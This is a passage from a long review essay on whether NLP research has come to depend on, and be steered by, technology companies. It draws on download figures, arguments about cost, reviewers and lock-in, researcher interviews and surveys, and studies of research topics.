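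A more likely explanation is that many popular uploads are copies or adaptations of company models. Volunteers compress large models to run on ordinary computers, or convert them for a particular program. Three groups that do this received more than 22 percent of recent downloads. Downloads in the table seem to be counted under whoever uploaded the file, so a compressed copy of a DeepSeek model would count for the volunteers, but a researcher who used it would probably just write "DeepSeek" in the paper.

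The downloads also cover much more than language research, and most of the people downloading these models are presumably not writing papers. Image generators accounted for 23 percent of downloads in 2025 and text generators for 20 percent. Many of the individual users in the table became popular by adapting Stable Diffusion, an image generator, to particular artistic styles.

Even a download of a language model may not mean that anyone used it. Some software automatically downloads the same old model each time its developers run tests. Longpre and colleagues, four of whom work at Hugging Face, counted at most one download per user per day. For some analyses, they also excluded downloads of models more than a year old.

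In one of those analyses, the group credited adapted models to the developers of the original models. Google, Meta and OpenAI still lost most of their share, while DeepSeek and Qwen gained. This fits Dunivin's finding that Chinese companies are replacing American ones in some research. The group did not publish the same calculation for companies as a whole, which would be the best figure to compare with the papers.

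They also found that the most popular open-weight models have become less open. Models with public training data received 79 percent of downloads up to 2022 but about 40 percent in 2025. A researcher who switches from GPT to an open-weight model can keep a copy that no company can retire, but often still can't find out what data it was trained on.

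## Arguments about whether dependence steers research

Usage figures can't show whether depending on companies changes what researchers study. So far, people have argued about it mainly by proposing ways it could happen and by pointing to how industry money affected other sciences.

### Collaboration, reliance and capture

In a collaboration, each side contributes to something both want, as when Quora helped the GLUE team. Aitken and colleagues ask whether a relationship is still a collaboration when one side has no alternative. Suppose a doctoral student can test an idea only by spending a summer at Google, because the university can't afford the computing. The student and Google may both be pleased with the paper, but the student could not have written it without Google.

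A project relies on a company if it would fail without the company's contribution. A group that studies how to adapt a model with 32 billion parameters relies on whoever trained it. A university team that picks Alibaba's Qwen because it scores highest may not rely on Alibaba, but it still relies on companies in general if every acceptable substitute comes from a company. If a nonprofit's model would also work, but reviewers would find its scores unimpressive, the team's reliance is due more to the reviewers than to the model.

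Capture means that industry influence changes which questions researchers ask or how they present the answers. The clearest cases involve companies' own staff. Biometric Update's *Big Tech control over AI research* reports that Google fired the researcher Timnit Gebru after she criticised its work on large language models. Google said she had resigned. It is harder to say whether the many papers on what grammatical information BERT encodes show capture. They would not exist if Google had kept BERT private, but researchers had already been asking the same questions about earlier networks, so Google changed which model they tested but perhaps little else.

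### What would researchers have studied otherwise?

Anyone who claims that companies have captured NLP research has to say what researchers would have studied without company-built datasets and models. They also have to say what would have replaced them, because the answer can depend heavily on the replacement.

BERT changed what people studied, since much of the NLP research of the following years would have been impossible without a model like it. But if a public laboratory had released an equally good model instead, most of the same papers might have appeared using that model. Comparing BERT with this alternative is a fairer test of company influence than comparing it with no model at all, which mostly measures the effect of having a good model.

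A change in the research agenda isn't necessarily harmful, even if it is proven. In *What, Me Worry?*, Holman (2021) discusses the philosophers' point that a field may have no single correct agenda. He adds that some agendas can still be plainly bad, as when the tobacco industry funded research that questioned the link between smoking and cancer. A critic of company influence in NLP therefore has to show that the agenda changed and also argue that the lost questions mattered more than the ones that replaced them.

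### Some questions cost too much

The argument from cost is that ordinary university groups can't afford to study questions that require training a large model. *Tip of the Iceberg* (2025), a report from ITIF, a Washington think tank that defends large technology companies, puts the computing for a competitive language model at more than $100 million. Someone who wants to know how such a model would turn out if it learned from a different mix of text has to hope that a company tries it and publishes the result. Most researchers will choose a question they can afford, which often means studying or adapting a model that a company has already released.

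But these experiments would cost just as much if OpenAI and Google didn't exist. Universities could never have afforded them, so companies did not take them away. Companies have also helped small groups do more by giving models away. A group with one graphics card could adapt BERT to problems that would otherwise have needed far more labelled data. ITIF argues more broadly that the thousands of papers large technology firms publish each year contribute to public knowledge.

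This is a good reply to the claim that companies have reduced the number of questions researchers can afford to study, but a weaker reply to the claim that companies have changed which of those questions researchers choose. If adapting Qwen produces a paper in two months and a less fashionable project takes a year, a student with a deadline may choose Qwen even though both options are open.

Company spending can also raise the standard that small groups have to meet. Aitken and colleagues cite research showing that more computing power alone can sometimes raise benchmark scores. They worry that researchers with small budgets can work on some problems only by partnering with companies, which may not suit the researchers' values, and that less prestigious universities may struggle to find a company partner at all.

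### Reviewers want a familiar comparison

Reviewers want to know whether a new method beats what people already use, so they ask for results on a standard model. Authors expect this and plan for it. Over time, they may stop proposing projects that can't produce such results or that would compare poorly with the standard model.

Dependence on pretrained models puts research on new network designs at the most risk. Suppose a university group invents a better design than BERT's but can only afford to train it on 100 million words. BERT was trained on more than 30 times as much text and will probably score higher. The comparison doesn't show whether the lower score comes from a worse design or a smaller budget, but reviewers may still reject the paper, and the group may spend its next year fine-tuning BERT.

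This argument assumes that reviewers make such demands, which can be checked partly through researchers' own accounts. Shared comparisons are also useful, because without them authors could make any method look good by comparing it with a weak one. Adding a comparison usually doesn't change the research question. For example, a team that works on summarising Swahili news can report GPT's score and continue its work. Pressure to include these comparisons probably changes topics mainly where comparison with the standard model is unfair, or where nobody can run that model under the conditions the study needs.

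Conferences can also change what reviewers may ask for. ACL Rolling Review, which handles reviewing for the main NLP conferences, tells reviewers not to request closed models as baselines. Michaelov and colleagues know of no other research venue with a policy on studying closed language models. As they describe it, the guidance covers only closed models, so a reviewer could still ask for results on Llama or Qwen.

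### Some questions need information that companies withhold

The argument from access is easier to check than the others, because one can list what a study needs and see whether the company provides it. Michaelov and colleagues do this for closed models and identify three problems.

The versioning problem is that owners can change a model without renaming it. The performance of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on a test of recognising prime numbers differed by up to 60 percent between their March and June 2023 versions. The credit assignment problem is that owners can attach hidden components, such as a calculator, to a model. The information restriction problem is that the system returns only text, but many tests need the probabilities the model gave to possible words.

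In one of their examples, somebody forgets a pillow on a camping trip and stuffs an old sweater with something instead. Leaves would be an odd choice but would work, while water would not. A researcher can test whether a model has some grasp of this by checking that it gives "leaves" a higher probability than "water". A closed model might answer "clothes", which is sensible but doesn't show how it compares leaves with water. Asking the model for its probabilities doesn't help, because the numbers it writes may not match the ones it computed.

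The table follows their scheme, with a row added for research on training data, which they discuss separately.

| What a study wants to establish | What it needs | Closed model enough? | Open weights enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some system can do this task | One set of outputs | Yes | Yes |
| A solution that people can check, such as a proof | The output | Yes | Yes |
| How well a model performs | A fixed version, and often word probabilities | Only in principle | Yes |
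| Which of two models is better | The same, plus knowledge of any added components | Only in principle | Yes |
| What explains a behaviour, judging from outputs | The same | Only in principle | Yes |
| Which parts of the network produce a behaviour | Weights and internal states | No | Sometimes |
| How training data shaped a behaviour | Training data, often with saved copies from during training | No | Often not |

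This is possible only in principle because the owner would first have to solve the problems, for example by promising to keep old versions available. Michaelov and colleagues know of no owner that does so. They also make an exception for research on how products affect people.

This steers research only if researchers also give up the questions in the lower rows, and they have other options. The developers of the language models Pythia, OLMo and SmolLM have published the training data, the code and copies of the models saved during training, so a researcher can now study how training data shapes a model's grammar. In the United States, the publicly funded National Deep Inference Fabric lets researchers inspect the internal states of widely used open-weight models for free.

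Secrecy prevents researchers from studying the same question in GPT or Claude. How much this matters depends on whether findings from open models also hold for closed ones, which is hard to check without access to both. The restriction matters most for critical research on a particular product. Abdalla and Abdalla (2020) argue in *The Grey Hoodie Project* that such work is nearly impossible unless the company grants access, so researchers who want to do it have to accept a conflict of interest.

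### Each use makes the next more likely

Once many people have used a model, newcomers can find working code, advice and published scores to compare with, so the model becomes a better choice even if nobody has improved it. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) showed how this can lead everybody to adopt the same technology, which may not be the best one.

His model is easy to adapt to research groups choosing between two pretrained models, A and B. Suppose half the groups naturally prefer A and half prefer B, and each group values its favourite at 10 points and the other at 5. Every earlier paper that used a model adds 2 points to that model's value for all groups. The groups choose one after another, in random order, and each takes whichever model is worth more to it at the time.

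| Paper | Natural favourite | Value of A | Value of B | Choice | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 10 | 5 | A | 1 |
| 2 | A | 12 | 5 | A | 2 |
| 3 | B | 9 | 10 | B | 1 |
| 4 | A | 14 | 7 | A | 2 |
| 5 | A | 16 | 7 | A | 3 |
| 6 | B | 13 | 12 | A | 4 |

The sixth group would otherwise choose B, but it chooses A because four papers have already used A and only one has used B. Every later group also chooses A. Once either model leads by three papers, all later groups choose it, and reaching that lead takes nine papers on average. If two or three of the early groups had published in a different order, the later groups could all have chosen B.

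The model that wins can also be the worse one. Suppose each paper that used B added 2.5 points to its value instead of 2. The choices in the table stay the same. After 100 papers, 99 of them using A, A is worth 208 points to groups that naturally prefer it and 203 to the others. If all 100 papers had used B, B would have been worth 255 points to the groups that naturally prefer A and 260 to the others. Every group would have been better off, but no single group gains by switching.

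Arthur's groups choose only once, though, while NLP researchers can choose again for every paper. They do switch, as the rapid decline of BERT-era models shows, so lock-in to one model doesn't seem to last long. It may last longer for things that many models share, such as benchmarks, software and the Transformer design.

Hardware may also steer research. Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, argued in her 2020 essay *The Hardware Lottery* that an idea can win because it suits the available chips and software, not because it is better than its rivals. Neural networks went decades without suitable hardware, and some of the ideas losing out today may be in the same position. An NLP researcher whose design runs slowly on graphics processors has a reason to drop it, regardless of who makes the standard pretrained model.

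Credit can accumulate in a similar way even if the work itself doesn't become more useful. In 1968, the sociologist Robert Merton described how famous scientists get more credit than unknown ones for comparable work, which he called the Matthew effect. If this also applies to laboratories, a Google model could attract more attention than an equally good university model, and that attention could start the process in the table.

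In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, the economists Liebowitz and Margolis object to treating every such outcome as a mistake. An early choice may lead to a result as good as any other, or to one that people regret but could not have foreseen. They count it as a market failure only if people knew of a better option and could feasibly have reached it. They think this is rare, because the losses give somebody a reason to organise a switch. By their standard, choosing BERT in 2018 was not an avoidable error, because nobody could have known then whether a rival would have turned out better after years of shared effort. The choice could still have changed what people studied, which is much easier to establish than market failure.

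A more basic difficulty with using lock-in as an argument about companies is that Arthur's model doesn't depend on who made the technology. A university dataset such as the Penn Treebank can become standard in the same way. A company can speed up the process by giving away an expensive model, but the field might have settled just as firmly on an equally good one from a public laboratory.

### What industry money has done to research

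Whittaker (2021) argues in *The Steep Cost of Capture* that the past decade's advances came mainly from data and computing power that a few companies hold, not from fundamental scientific breakthroughs. She thinks this gives those companies great influence over the direction of AI and over the universities that want to study it. She may understate the role of science, since the Transformer was a new idea, though it was also expensive to use. But even if the breakthroughs were real, researchers would still need the companies' resources to build on them, so her worry about dependence would still apply.

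Abdalla and Abdalla compare large technology companies with the tobacco industry, which spent hundreds of millions of dollars on academic research through a council it had created. Those in charge of the money rejected proposals that acknowledged that smoking was dangerous, and instead funded basic cancer research and studies of other possible causes of lung cancer, such as keeping birds. Much of the science was good, but the choice of which questions to fund did harm.

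The Abdallas looked up the funding of computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto. Of the 149 whose funding they could determine, 77 had received grants or awards from a large technology company. They could not determine it for another 118. Among those who had published on AI ethics, 19 of 33 (58 percent) had received such funding, and the Abdallas conclude that companies can influence what these professors work on. The share was also 58 percent among AI professors in general, so companies don't seem to have singled out ethics. The figures also can't show whether anyone changed topic to get the money.

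The Abdallas argue that funding can skew research even when the funder doesn't intend to manipulate academics. If applicants and funders have different ideas of fairness, for example, applicants will learn to propose what the funders like. The Abdallas don't claim that technology companies are trying to manipulate academics, though they point out that the tobacco companies' intentions became known only through lawsuits. They also concede that the analogy with tobacco companies is imperfect, because most people think technology companies have done more good than harm.

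People who study research policy tend to view industry ties much more favourably. Aitken and colleagues write that Gulbrandsen and Smeby (2005), in *Industry funding and university professors' research performance*, found that professors in Norway with industry funding published more and that the money let them pursue newer and more interesting topics. If so, industry changed their agendas in a way they welcomed. These professors were also more likely than their colleagues to call their research applied.

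Holman tries to explain why philosophers of science, who mostly condemn industry ties, reach such different conclusions from policy researchers. He compared a review article from each field and found no references in common, though each article had more than 100. Policy researchers count publications and citations across thousands of academics. These counts can't show whether a study was sound or its question worth asking. Philosophers usually start from a known scandal, often one in which a company was testing the safety of its own product. They rarely look at cases where a company profits from getting the right answer, such as an oil company that pays for geology research to find oil.

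In NLP, a company that wants better translation has good reason to support honest research on translation, but less reason to welcome a study showing that its chatbot gives dangerous advice. Capture is therefore a more plausible concern for research on the harms of companies' products than for most work on making systems perform better.

The policy studies do report some drawbacks. In one that Holman cites, academics published more as the share of their projects involving industry rose to about 30 to 40 percent, and less beyond that. Other studies found that researchers with industry funding were twice as likely to refuse requests for data or materials.

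Hottenrott and Lawson (2013), in *Research grants, sources of ideas and the effects on academic research*, studied agendas more directly by surveying science and engineering groups at German universities about where their research ideas came from. Groups that received a larger share of their budget from industry were more likely to have agendas influenced by large firms. Groups that took ideas from large firms published less over the next seven years, and their papers were cited less, but groups that took ideas from small and medium-sized firms did not publish less. This is good evidence that industry funding and industry influence on research ideas are correlated, although groups that already liked industrial problems may simply have attracted more industry money.

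All of these studies concern funding or direct contact rather than the use of a company's model. The difference matters because a funder reads a proposal and can turn it down, whereas Google does not know what most people who downloaded BERT planned to do with it and could not have stopped them. The tobacco council's main method was to refuse money for unwelcome questions, and a company that releases a model as a free download has no similar way to block research. A company has more opportunity to steer research with a closed model, because it controls who can use the model and what they can see.

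### Public funders steer research too

In 1960, the US Department of Defense supplied 80 percent of federal investment in research and development, according to Common Wealth's *US Big Tech and the US Government*. Military agencies later paid for much of the Penn Treebank. Whittaker compares industry's influence on research to that of the US military during the Cold War, when, she writes, the military shaped academic research and punished scholars who dissented. Her argument therefore applies to any dominant funder, public or private.

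Public money may not remove companies' influence either. The US government planned the National AI Research Resource as a shared computing and data service for academics. During the planning, the AI Now Institute (2023), a research group that Whittaker co-founded, argued that the resource would entrench corporate control over AI instead of countering it.

The stronger argument for public funding is that it gives researchers a wider variety of sources of support. Issues in Science and Technology's *Does university-industry collaboration adversely affect university research?* points out that if companies were the only source of new money, they could gain more influence than their share of university budgets suggests. A professor whose salary and past grants came from public money may still choose the next project to suit whoever is offering funds. Similarly, a university group that can get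 a good model from a company, a nonprofit or a public laboratory has less reason to plan its research around what any one of them releases.

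## What researchers say in interviews and surveys

Arguments about whether industry steers research depend partly on facts that only researchers can report, such as projects they gave up or experiments they ran because a reviewer wanted them. Their accounts are good evidence of what happened to them, but much weaker evidence of how the field would have developed without company models, since someone who drops a topic often doesn't know whether anybody else took it up.

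### Twenty-six interviews

*To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues, 2023) is based on interviews with 26 NLP researchers, 18 from universities and 8 from industry. Each interview took about an hour and covered how the person's research, funding, computing and software had changed over their career. The interviews ran from November 2022 to May 2023, and interviewees often brought up ChatGPT and GPT-4, which OpenAI released during that time.

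Team members first labelled passages from the interviews independently, then agreed on a common set of labels. Someone who had not attended the interview applied those labels to it, and the team revised the labels at weekly meetings. The paper reports what "several" or "many" people thought but gives no counts, so it shows what kinds of experience researchers had but not how common each was.

The older interviewees remembered a time before benchmarks, when the American military research agency DARPA funded language research without asking for specific results. Researchers presented small demonstrations, which colleagues judged by eye. One interviewee credited Anthony Tether, who became DARPA's director in 2001, with demanding scores every year. Some missed the earlier willingness to take risks, but many thought benchmarks had helped the field by making methods comparable.

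By 2023, nearly all the interviewees thought benchmarks were no longer enough. Many academics complained that the field rewarded higher scores above everything else. Interviewees from industry often complained instead that academic benchmarks don't resemble real tasks. If their view is typical, company researchers are not the ones keeping academic benchmarks in use.

Interviewees also said that shared software influences which methods researchers choose. Researchers used to write their own code or use their group's, but now most use the same few tools, such as PyTorch and Hugging Face's libraries. One interviewee said that "things that software makes easy, people are going to do." Gururaja's group call this a software lottery, after Hooker's hardware lottery. With the shared tools, new students could start producing results in a few weeks instead of six months, and groups took on bigger projects.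 But research that the tools didn't support became harder by comparison, and some interviewees feared that this was making the field's work more incremental.

Shared tools also hid mistakes. One interviewee had used popular evaluation code that greatly inflated scores on a well-known dataset. Another recalled finding out an hour before a deadline that the students on a paper had mixed up two tokenizers. They submitted it anyway, and it was published with the error.

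Several interviewees worried about how many researchers used the same pretrained models. Gururaja and colleagues checked citations in the ACL Anthology and found that 46.7 percent of its 2021 papers cited BERT. No other paper they checked was cited by more than 27 percent of the Anthology's papers in any year. Most interviewees doubted that experiments on closed models were scientifically valid. One, who worked on large models in industry, compared these models to the particle collider at CERN, which physicists share because nobody could afford a second one. Gururaja and colleagues point out that the collider is a public project, unlike most large language models.

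Interviewees who complained about companies' influence mostly raised the subject themselves, since the prepared questions did not mention it. One recalled that nobody used to expect an academic system to match Google's accuracy, but said reviewers now do. Many thought universities were increasingly unable to build large systems. People at large technology companies said they were short of computing power too.

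The strongest complaint about reviewers came from one person, who said that if you try to break with the current paradigm, "you're gonna get bad reviews, and that's fatal these days." According to the participant numbers, the same person is quoted five other times in the paper, including once about papers written to gain another 2 percent on a benchmark. Far more interviewees blamed the field's rapid growth, which had left much of the reviewing to junior researchers.

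### Projects that people dropped

Quanta Magazine (2025) interviewed 19 current and former NLP researchers for an oral history, and several described changing direction. Anna Rogers, now editor-in-chief of ACL Rolling Review, was a postdoc when Google released BERT. She remembers her group concluding that "we will just have to work on BERT because that's what's trending." Julian Michael, then a doctoral student, said researchers dropped a great many projects at that time.

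ChatGPT had a bigger effect. Iz Beltagy of the Allen Institute for AI said many of the problems people were working on disappeared in a day. Thomas McCoy, a linguist at Yale, said ChatGPT ended entire types of research, not just individual projects.

Judging by these accounts, company releases almost certainly changed what some researchers worked on. But researchers also abandon a problem once it is solved, whether or not a company solved it. Rogers's account is better evidence of steering because her group followed a trend rather than abandoning a solved problem, though the same trend might have started if a university had released BERT.

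OpenAI's secrecy put some researchers off at first. Samuel Bowman, then at New York University and now at Anthropic, recalled that for a while the field frowned on papers mainly about GPT-3 because it was a private product that researchers had to pay to use. Rogers considered making another benchmark but lost interest, because testing GPT-3 seemed to her like "product testing for free." This reluctance doesn't seem to have lasted, since Dong and colleagues found closed models in most papers at the main conferences by 2024.

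The clearest case of a company choosing a researcher's topic involved one of its own employees, Nazneen Rajani of Hugging Face, where research staff had mostly chosen their own projects. Soon after ChatGPT appeared, her manager told her that the company had fired some of the research team and that those who remained would either build large models or train them to follow instructions. He advised her to pick one.

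Christopher Potts, who chairs Stanford's linguistics department, told Quanta Magazine that every big corporation was trying to influence what the field does. He gave no example in the published interview. He also said that sentiment classification, which he used to focus on, had become peripheral as the field turned to generating text. The field's agenda did change, but this doesn't show that any company wanted it to.

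### The 2022 survey of opinions

*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) reports the results of the NLP Community Metasurvey, which asked researchers whether private firms have too much influence on the direction of the field. The survey ran in May and June 2022, about six months before ChatGPT was released. The analysis covers 327 people who had co-authored at least two papers at ACL venues in the previous three years, about 5 percent of those eligible. Among these respondents, 73 percent worked in academia and 22 percent in industry.

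Respondents agreed or disagreed with each statement, then guessed what share of the field would agree. The figures in the table come from the version that Michael and colleagues (2023) published at ACL and leave out people who didn't take a side.

| Statement (shortened) | Agreed | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Private firms have too much influence | 77% | 61% |
| Industry will produce the most widely cited papers of the next 10 years | 86% | 64% |
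| The field focuses too much on benchmark scores | 88% | 65% |
| The field focuses too much on scaling up models | 72% | 58% |
| NLP should draw more on other relevant fields | 82% | 53% |
| Scaling up existing techniques could solve practically any important problem | 17% | 47% |

The text of the 2022 version gives lower figures for the first two statements, 74 and 82 percent. Those may be shares of all respondents, since about one person in twenty taking no side would explain the difference. The same text says that agreement with both statements was underestimated by more than 15 points, which fits 77 percent for the first statement but not 74.

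Among academics, 82 percent were critical of private firms, compared with 58 percent of people in industry. The sample's academic majority therefore raises the total, but if half the respondents had come from each sector, about 70 percent would still have been critical.

The question measures disapproval more than influence. Someone who thinks companies largely decide what the field studies, and is content with that, could disagree with the statement. The question also doesn't cover whether companies changed respondents' own work. People who thought firms had too much influence also tended to think the field focused too much on scale (a correlation of 0.43), so some may have been objecting to expensive research on ever larger models, whoever pays for it.

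The statement about citations is a forecast, and most respondents who expected industry to lead in citations did not necessarily welcome that outcome. Some respondents commented that citations are a poor measure of a paper's value.

Respondents underestimated how many colleagues shared the critical views, partly because of how the survey recorded their guesses. They picked one of five ranges, such as 80–100 percent, and Michael and colleagues averaged the midpoints, so the average guess could never exceed 90 percent. People who don't know also tend to pick the middle range, which pulls the average towards 50 percent. The average guess of 47 percent for scaling could mean that researchers overestimated its popularity or that they didn't know.

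Misjudging what colleagues think could affect what people study. Michael and colleagues give the example of a junior researcher who avoids an important topic because it seems unlikely to get past reviewers. If 82 percent of the field wants more ideas from linguistics and other disciplines but a student thinks only half does, the student may choose a safer project. Michael and colleagues did not ask in their survey whether anyone had done this.

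Nobody seems to have repeated the question about private firms since ChatGPT was released, so the 77 percent may be out of date. *Evolving Stances on Reproducibility* (2025) repeated a survey of NLP and machine-learning researchers, using identical questionnaires and collecting 149 responses in 2022 and another 149 in 2024, but the topic was whether others can reproduce published results. A panel on the future of AI research also surveyed 475 researchers, according to AIhub's *Report on the future of AI research* (2025), but they came from AI in general, not only NLP.

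In *Research Community Perspectives on Intelligence* (2025), only 16.2 percent of 303 researchers regarded developing intelligent systems as a goal of their research. Most of them had apparently not adopted the ambition that companies such as OpenAI advertise. But the sample included neuroscientists and others outside NLP, and researchers who don't share OpenAI's goals can still spend every day testing GPT.

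### How much computing researchers use and want

Many complaints in the interviews were about computing power. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* measured how much of it researchers use. It covers 5,889 papers on large pretrained models accepted at eight leading conferences between 2022 and 2024, and a smaller set of rejected papers. It also includes a survey of 229 first authors, who reported on 312 papers.

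Accepted papers used a median of four graphics processors (GPUs), but a few projects used so many that the mean was 46. Papers with a senior author in industry did not use significantly more GPUs than academic ones, and among the types of research compared, only pretraining needed significantly more. But a newer GPU can do far more work than an old one. When the researchers measured total computing speed rather than the number of GPUs, the highest totals came mostly from companies.

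These figures are rough, because only 16.5 percent of papers reported how many GPUs they used. For 140 papers, the researchers could compare the published number with what the first author told them. In 46 percent of cases the author had used more GPUs than the paper stated, and in 15 percent the author had used fewer. Some authors explained that they had left experiments out of the final paper or reported only the hardware used for their largest set of experiments.

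The questionnaire covered hardware, running time and costs, but not what the authors would have done with more resources. The median of four GPUs might mean that most good questions take little computing power to study, or that researchers choose questions they can study with the GPUs they have.

In spring and summer 2022, Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues asked AI researchers in the United States about these limits directly, in a survey reported in *Resource Democratization* (2024). They received 410 complete and 123 partial responses, and 143 of the respondents had NLP as one of their fields.

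Over the previous two years, 76 percent of respondents had at least sometimes revised a project because they lacked computing power. However, 43 percent had never rejected a project for that reason, and respondents more often rejected or abandoned projects for lack of data or people. If their budget doubled, about half would first hire somebody, and about a fifth would first buy computing power.

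Academics were more likely than industry researchers to say that their need for computing had grown faster than their access to it, but they were not significantly more worried that a shortage would limit their future contributions. The most worried were academics who already used a great deal of computing. This suggests that the problem is serious for a minority. That minority probably includes people who train language models, but too few of them took the survey to support firm conclusions about that group.

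In the written comments, one respondent said that "papers are often rejected on the grounds of limited experiments" when the real cause was a lack of computing power. Another deliberately chose projects that didn't need much computing or other scarce resources, and thought there were "several lifetimes worth" of them. That person could truthfully report never rejecting a project for lack of computing, even though cost had influenced every choice. The 43 percent may include others like this, so it may overstate the share of researchers unaffected by cost.

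Gelles and colleagues finished their survey before ChatGPT, and the balance may have changed since.

### Who is missing

Most of this evidence comes from people who succeeded in the field, and most of them were in the United States. Gururaja and colleagues interviewed only people with at least three publications, and the academics among them all worked at universities that do a lot of research. One of the 26 interviewees worked outside the United States. In the Metasurvey, 58 percent of respondents lived in the United States, compared with 35 percent of ACL's members, and only about ten respondents lived in China. Chinese researchers have since driven much of the move to Alibaba's Qwen, and may well have different views about depending on American companies.

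Most accounts of people leaving NLP are secondhand. One of Gururaja's interviewees knew linguists who had left because the focus on machine learning alienated them. Liam Dugan, a doctoral student at the University of Pennsylvania, told Quanta Magazine that nobody he knew had quit after ChatGPT, but that some students had become cynical or were dragging their feet. The interviews and surveys don't include students who never entered the field because their university had no GPUs.

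Surveys can also miss researchers who join companies. Three of the Metasurvey's eleven authors had taken jobs at Google, Cohere and Anthropic by the time it appeared at ACL. Anyone who makes such a move and stops publishing no longer meets the survey's requirement of two recent papers. If the people excluded this way are as relaxed about private firms as the industry researchers who responded, leaving them out makes the field look more critical of those firms than it is. Leaving out people who quit because they couldn't compete with companies has the opposite effect.

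## Comparing research topics across time and institutions

Interviews can show that some researchers dropped projects after a company released a model. Showing that a whole field changed direction requires publication records, but it is hard to tell from these whether researchers took up a new question or only a new tool. One group might sort film reviews with BERT in 2019 and with GPT-4 in 2024, while another might stop studying how models represent grammar because GPT-4's internal workings are secret. Only the second group has changed its question, but software that groups papers by vocabulary could easily record both as a change of topic.

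### Diversity in AI research

Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2020), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, studied AI papers posted to the preprint archive arXiv up to August 2020. They used a topic model, which finds sets of words that tend to appear in the same abstracts, and kept more than 550 topics.

They measured diversity in three ways. Balance is how evenly papers are spread over the topics. Weitzman diversity is how different the topics are from one another, regardless of how many papers each has. The Rao-Stirling index combines the two by multiplying the shares of each pair of topics by the distance between them. Suppose a field is split evenly between translation and summarisation, which often appear together and have a distance of 0.2. That pair contributes 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.05. If robot navigation replaced summarisation, at a distance of 0.8 from translation, the pair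 would contribute 0.20.

Balance and the Rao-Stirling index rose strongly after 2012 and levelled off from 2017. The group found a later decline in some checks, but the main results show only that AI research had stopped getting broader, which is milder than the paper's title suggests.

Company papers were less diverse than other papers on all three measures in repeated random samples of 1,000 papers of each kind. Companies concentrated on language, images, recommendation systems, advertising and computing hardware. They paid less attention to health, to law and ethics, and to AI methods outside deep learning.

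The evidence on individual organisations is weaker. Klinger and colleagues compared 188 of them, adjusting for how much each one published. Companies' research was less diverse in eight of nine estimates, but only two of the nine were clearly different from zero. The published table marks all nine as statistically significant, which doesn't match the test statistics printed beneath them. Klinger and colleagues also ran versions with a separate adjustment for each organisation, but these are hard to interpret because the model can't separate the effect of being a company from an organisation's other characteristics if it is a company in every year.

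MIT, Stanford, Berkeley, Carnegie Mellon, Google and Microsoft had some of the narrowest ranges of research topics, though these rankings are very uncertain. Elite American universities also collaborate with companies the most, and may have picked up the companies' interests. Or they may attract researchers who would have chosen the same fashionable problems anyway.

The main rival explanation for the levelling off is that deep learning worked, which gave researchers everywhere good reason to move to it. Klinger and colleagues accept that some of the earlier diversity may have come from inertia or a lack of skills. Companies' share of papers had not grown much, so their narrower interests can't explain the change unless companies also influenced other researchers. The group's evidence for this influence is that company papers received about twice as many citations, even after adjusting for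 topic, but a citation doesn't show that the person citing the paper changed subject.

Klinger and colleagues call their analysis descriptive and suggest tracking researchers who move to companies or start collaborating with them. Their results are also weak evidence about NLP in particular. Language was one of the fastest-growing areas in their data, so AI as a whole could have become narrower while NLP expanded.

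### What language-model papers are about

For *Topics, Authors, and Institutions in Large Language Model Research*, Movva, Balachandar and colleagues (2023) collected 16,979 preprints from January 2018 to September 2023 whose titles or abstracts contained terms such as "language model", "BERT" or "ChatGPT", and sorted them into 40 topics. Applications of large language models grew from 0.9 percent of these papers before 2023 to 7 percent in 2023. The topic of the models' effects on society also grew quickly, while "BERT & Embeddings" shrank.

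Part of that decline came from researchers changing tools. Movva and colleagues suggest that researchers may also have changed direction, since many papers in the topic examined models' internal workings, which GPT-4's users can't see. They didn't separate the two explanations. Their search terms also excluded any paper, on parsing for example, that never mentioned a language model, so we can't tell from their data which subjects people gave up to work on language models.

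Newcomers explain some of the shift. Half of the first authors in 2023 had never co-authored an NLP preprint before. They wrote more about applications, images and the natural sciences, while experienced NLP authors wrote more about interpretability, summarisation and making models smaller. The mix of topics could therefore have changed a lot even if established researchers had kept the same interests.

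*What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) makes a broader comparison, sorting NLP papers from an earlier and a later period into 70 topics. In 39 topics, covering 62 percent of the papers, neither period supplied more than 60 percent of the topic's papers after adjusting for each period's total number of papers. This is a loose definition of stability, because a topic can be one and a half times as common in one period as in the other and still count as stable. Dependency parsing (identifying the grammatical links between words) and word sense disambiguation (identifying which meaning of a word applies) were more common in the earlier period.

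The comparison served as a check for a study of writing style and did not test company influence. A decline in parsing looks more like a change in research direction than a decline in word embeddings does, because embeddings are a tool. But many researchers had studied parsing as a step towards translation or question answering, and they may have dropped it because pretrained models did those tasks well without it.

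Movva and colleagues compared papers from companies and universities, leaving out joint papers. They found that company papers were two to three times as likely to be about methods, especially efficiency and model design, while university papers were more often about legal documents, hate speech, or models' biases and harms.

Joint papers mostly resembled company papers in their topics. Movva's group calculated how over- or under-represented each topic was in each kind of paper, then compared the rankings. A correlation of 1 would mean identical rankings and −1 opposite ones. Joint papers had a correlation of 0.66 with company papers and −0.87 with university papers. The 0.66 is better evidence than the −0.87, which has a built-in cause. If the three kinds of paper together make up the average, any topic unusually common in two of them must be unusually rare in the third.

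This pattern is consistent with academics adopting companies' topics when they collaborate, and Movva and colleagues point out that many joint papers come from doctoral interns. But academics who already work on efficiency or translation are also the most likely to look for a company partner. The group say their data show how research shifted but don't explain why it did.

They also found that the share of papers from Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta fell from 19.3 percent before 2023 to 13.0 percent in 2023, as ChatGPT was becoming a popular subject. Companies can therefore write a smaller share of the research while their products become more central to it.

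Companies publish little on some topics for which they have the best data. According to the AI Disclosures Project's *We analyzed over 9,000 Generative AI Papers…* (2025), fewer than one in twenty papers from five leading AI companies dealt with how systems behave in everyday use. Lack of access can't explain this, since the companies run the systems. They may be avoiding bad publicity or keeping the results to themselves.

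### The values in influential papers

Capture can also affect how researchers present their work. In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2022) examined 100 of the most cited papers from two leading machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. They read each paper's abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion and recorded every quality presented as desirable.

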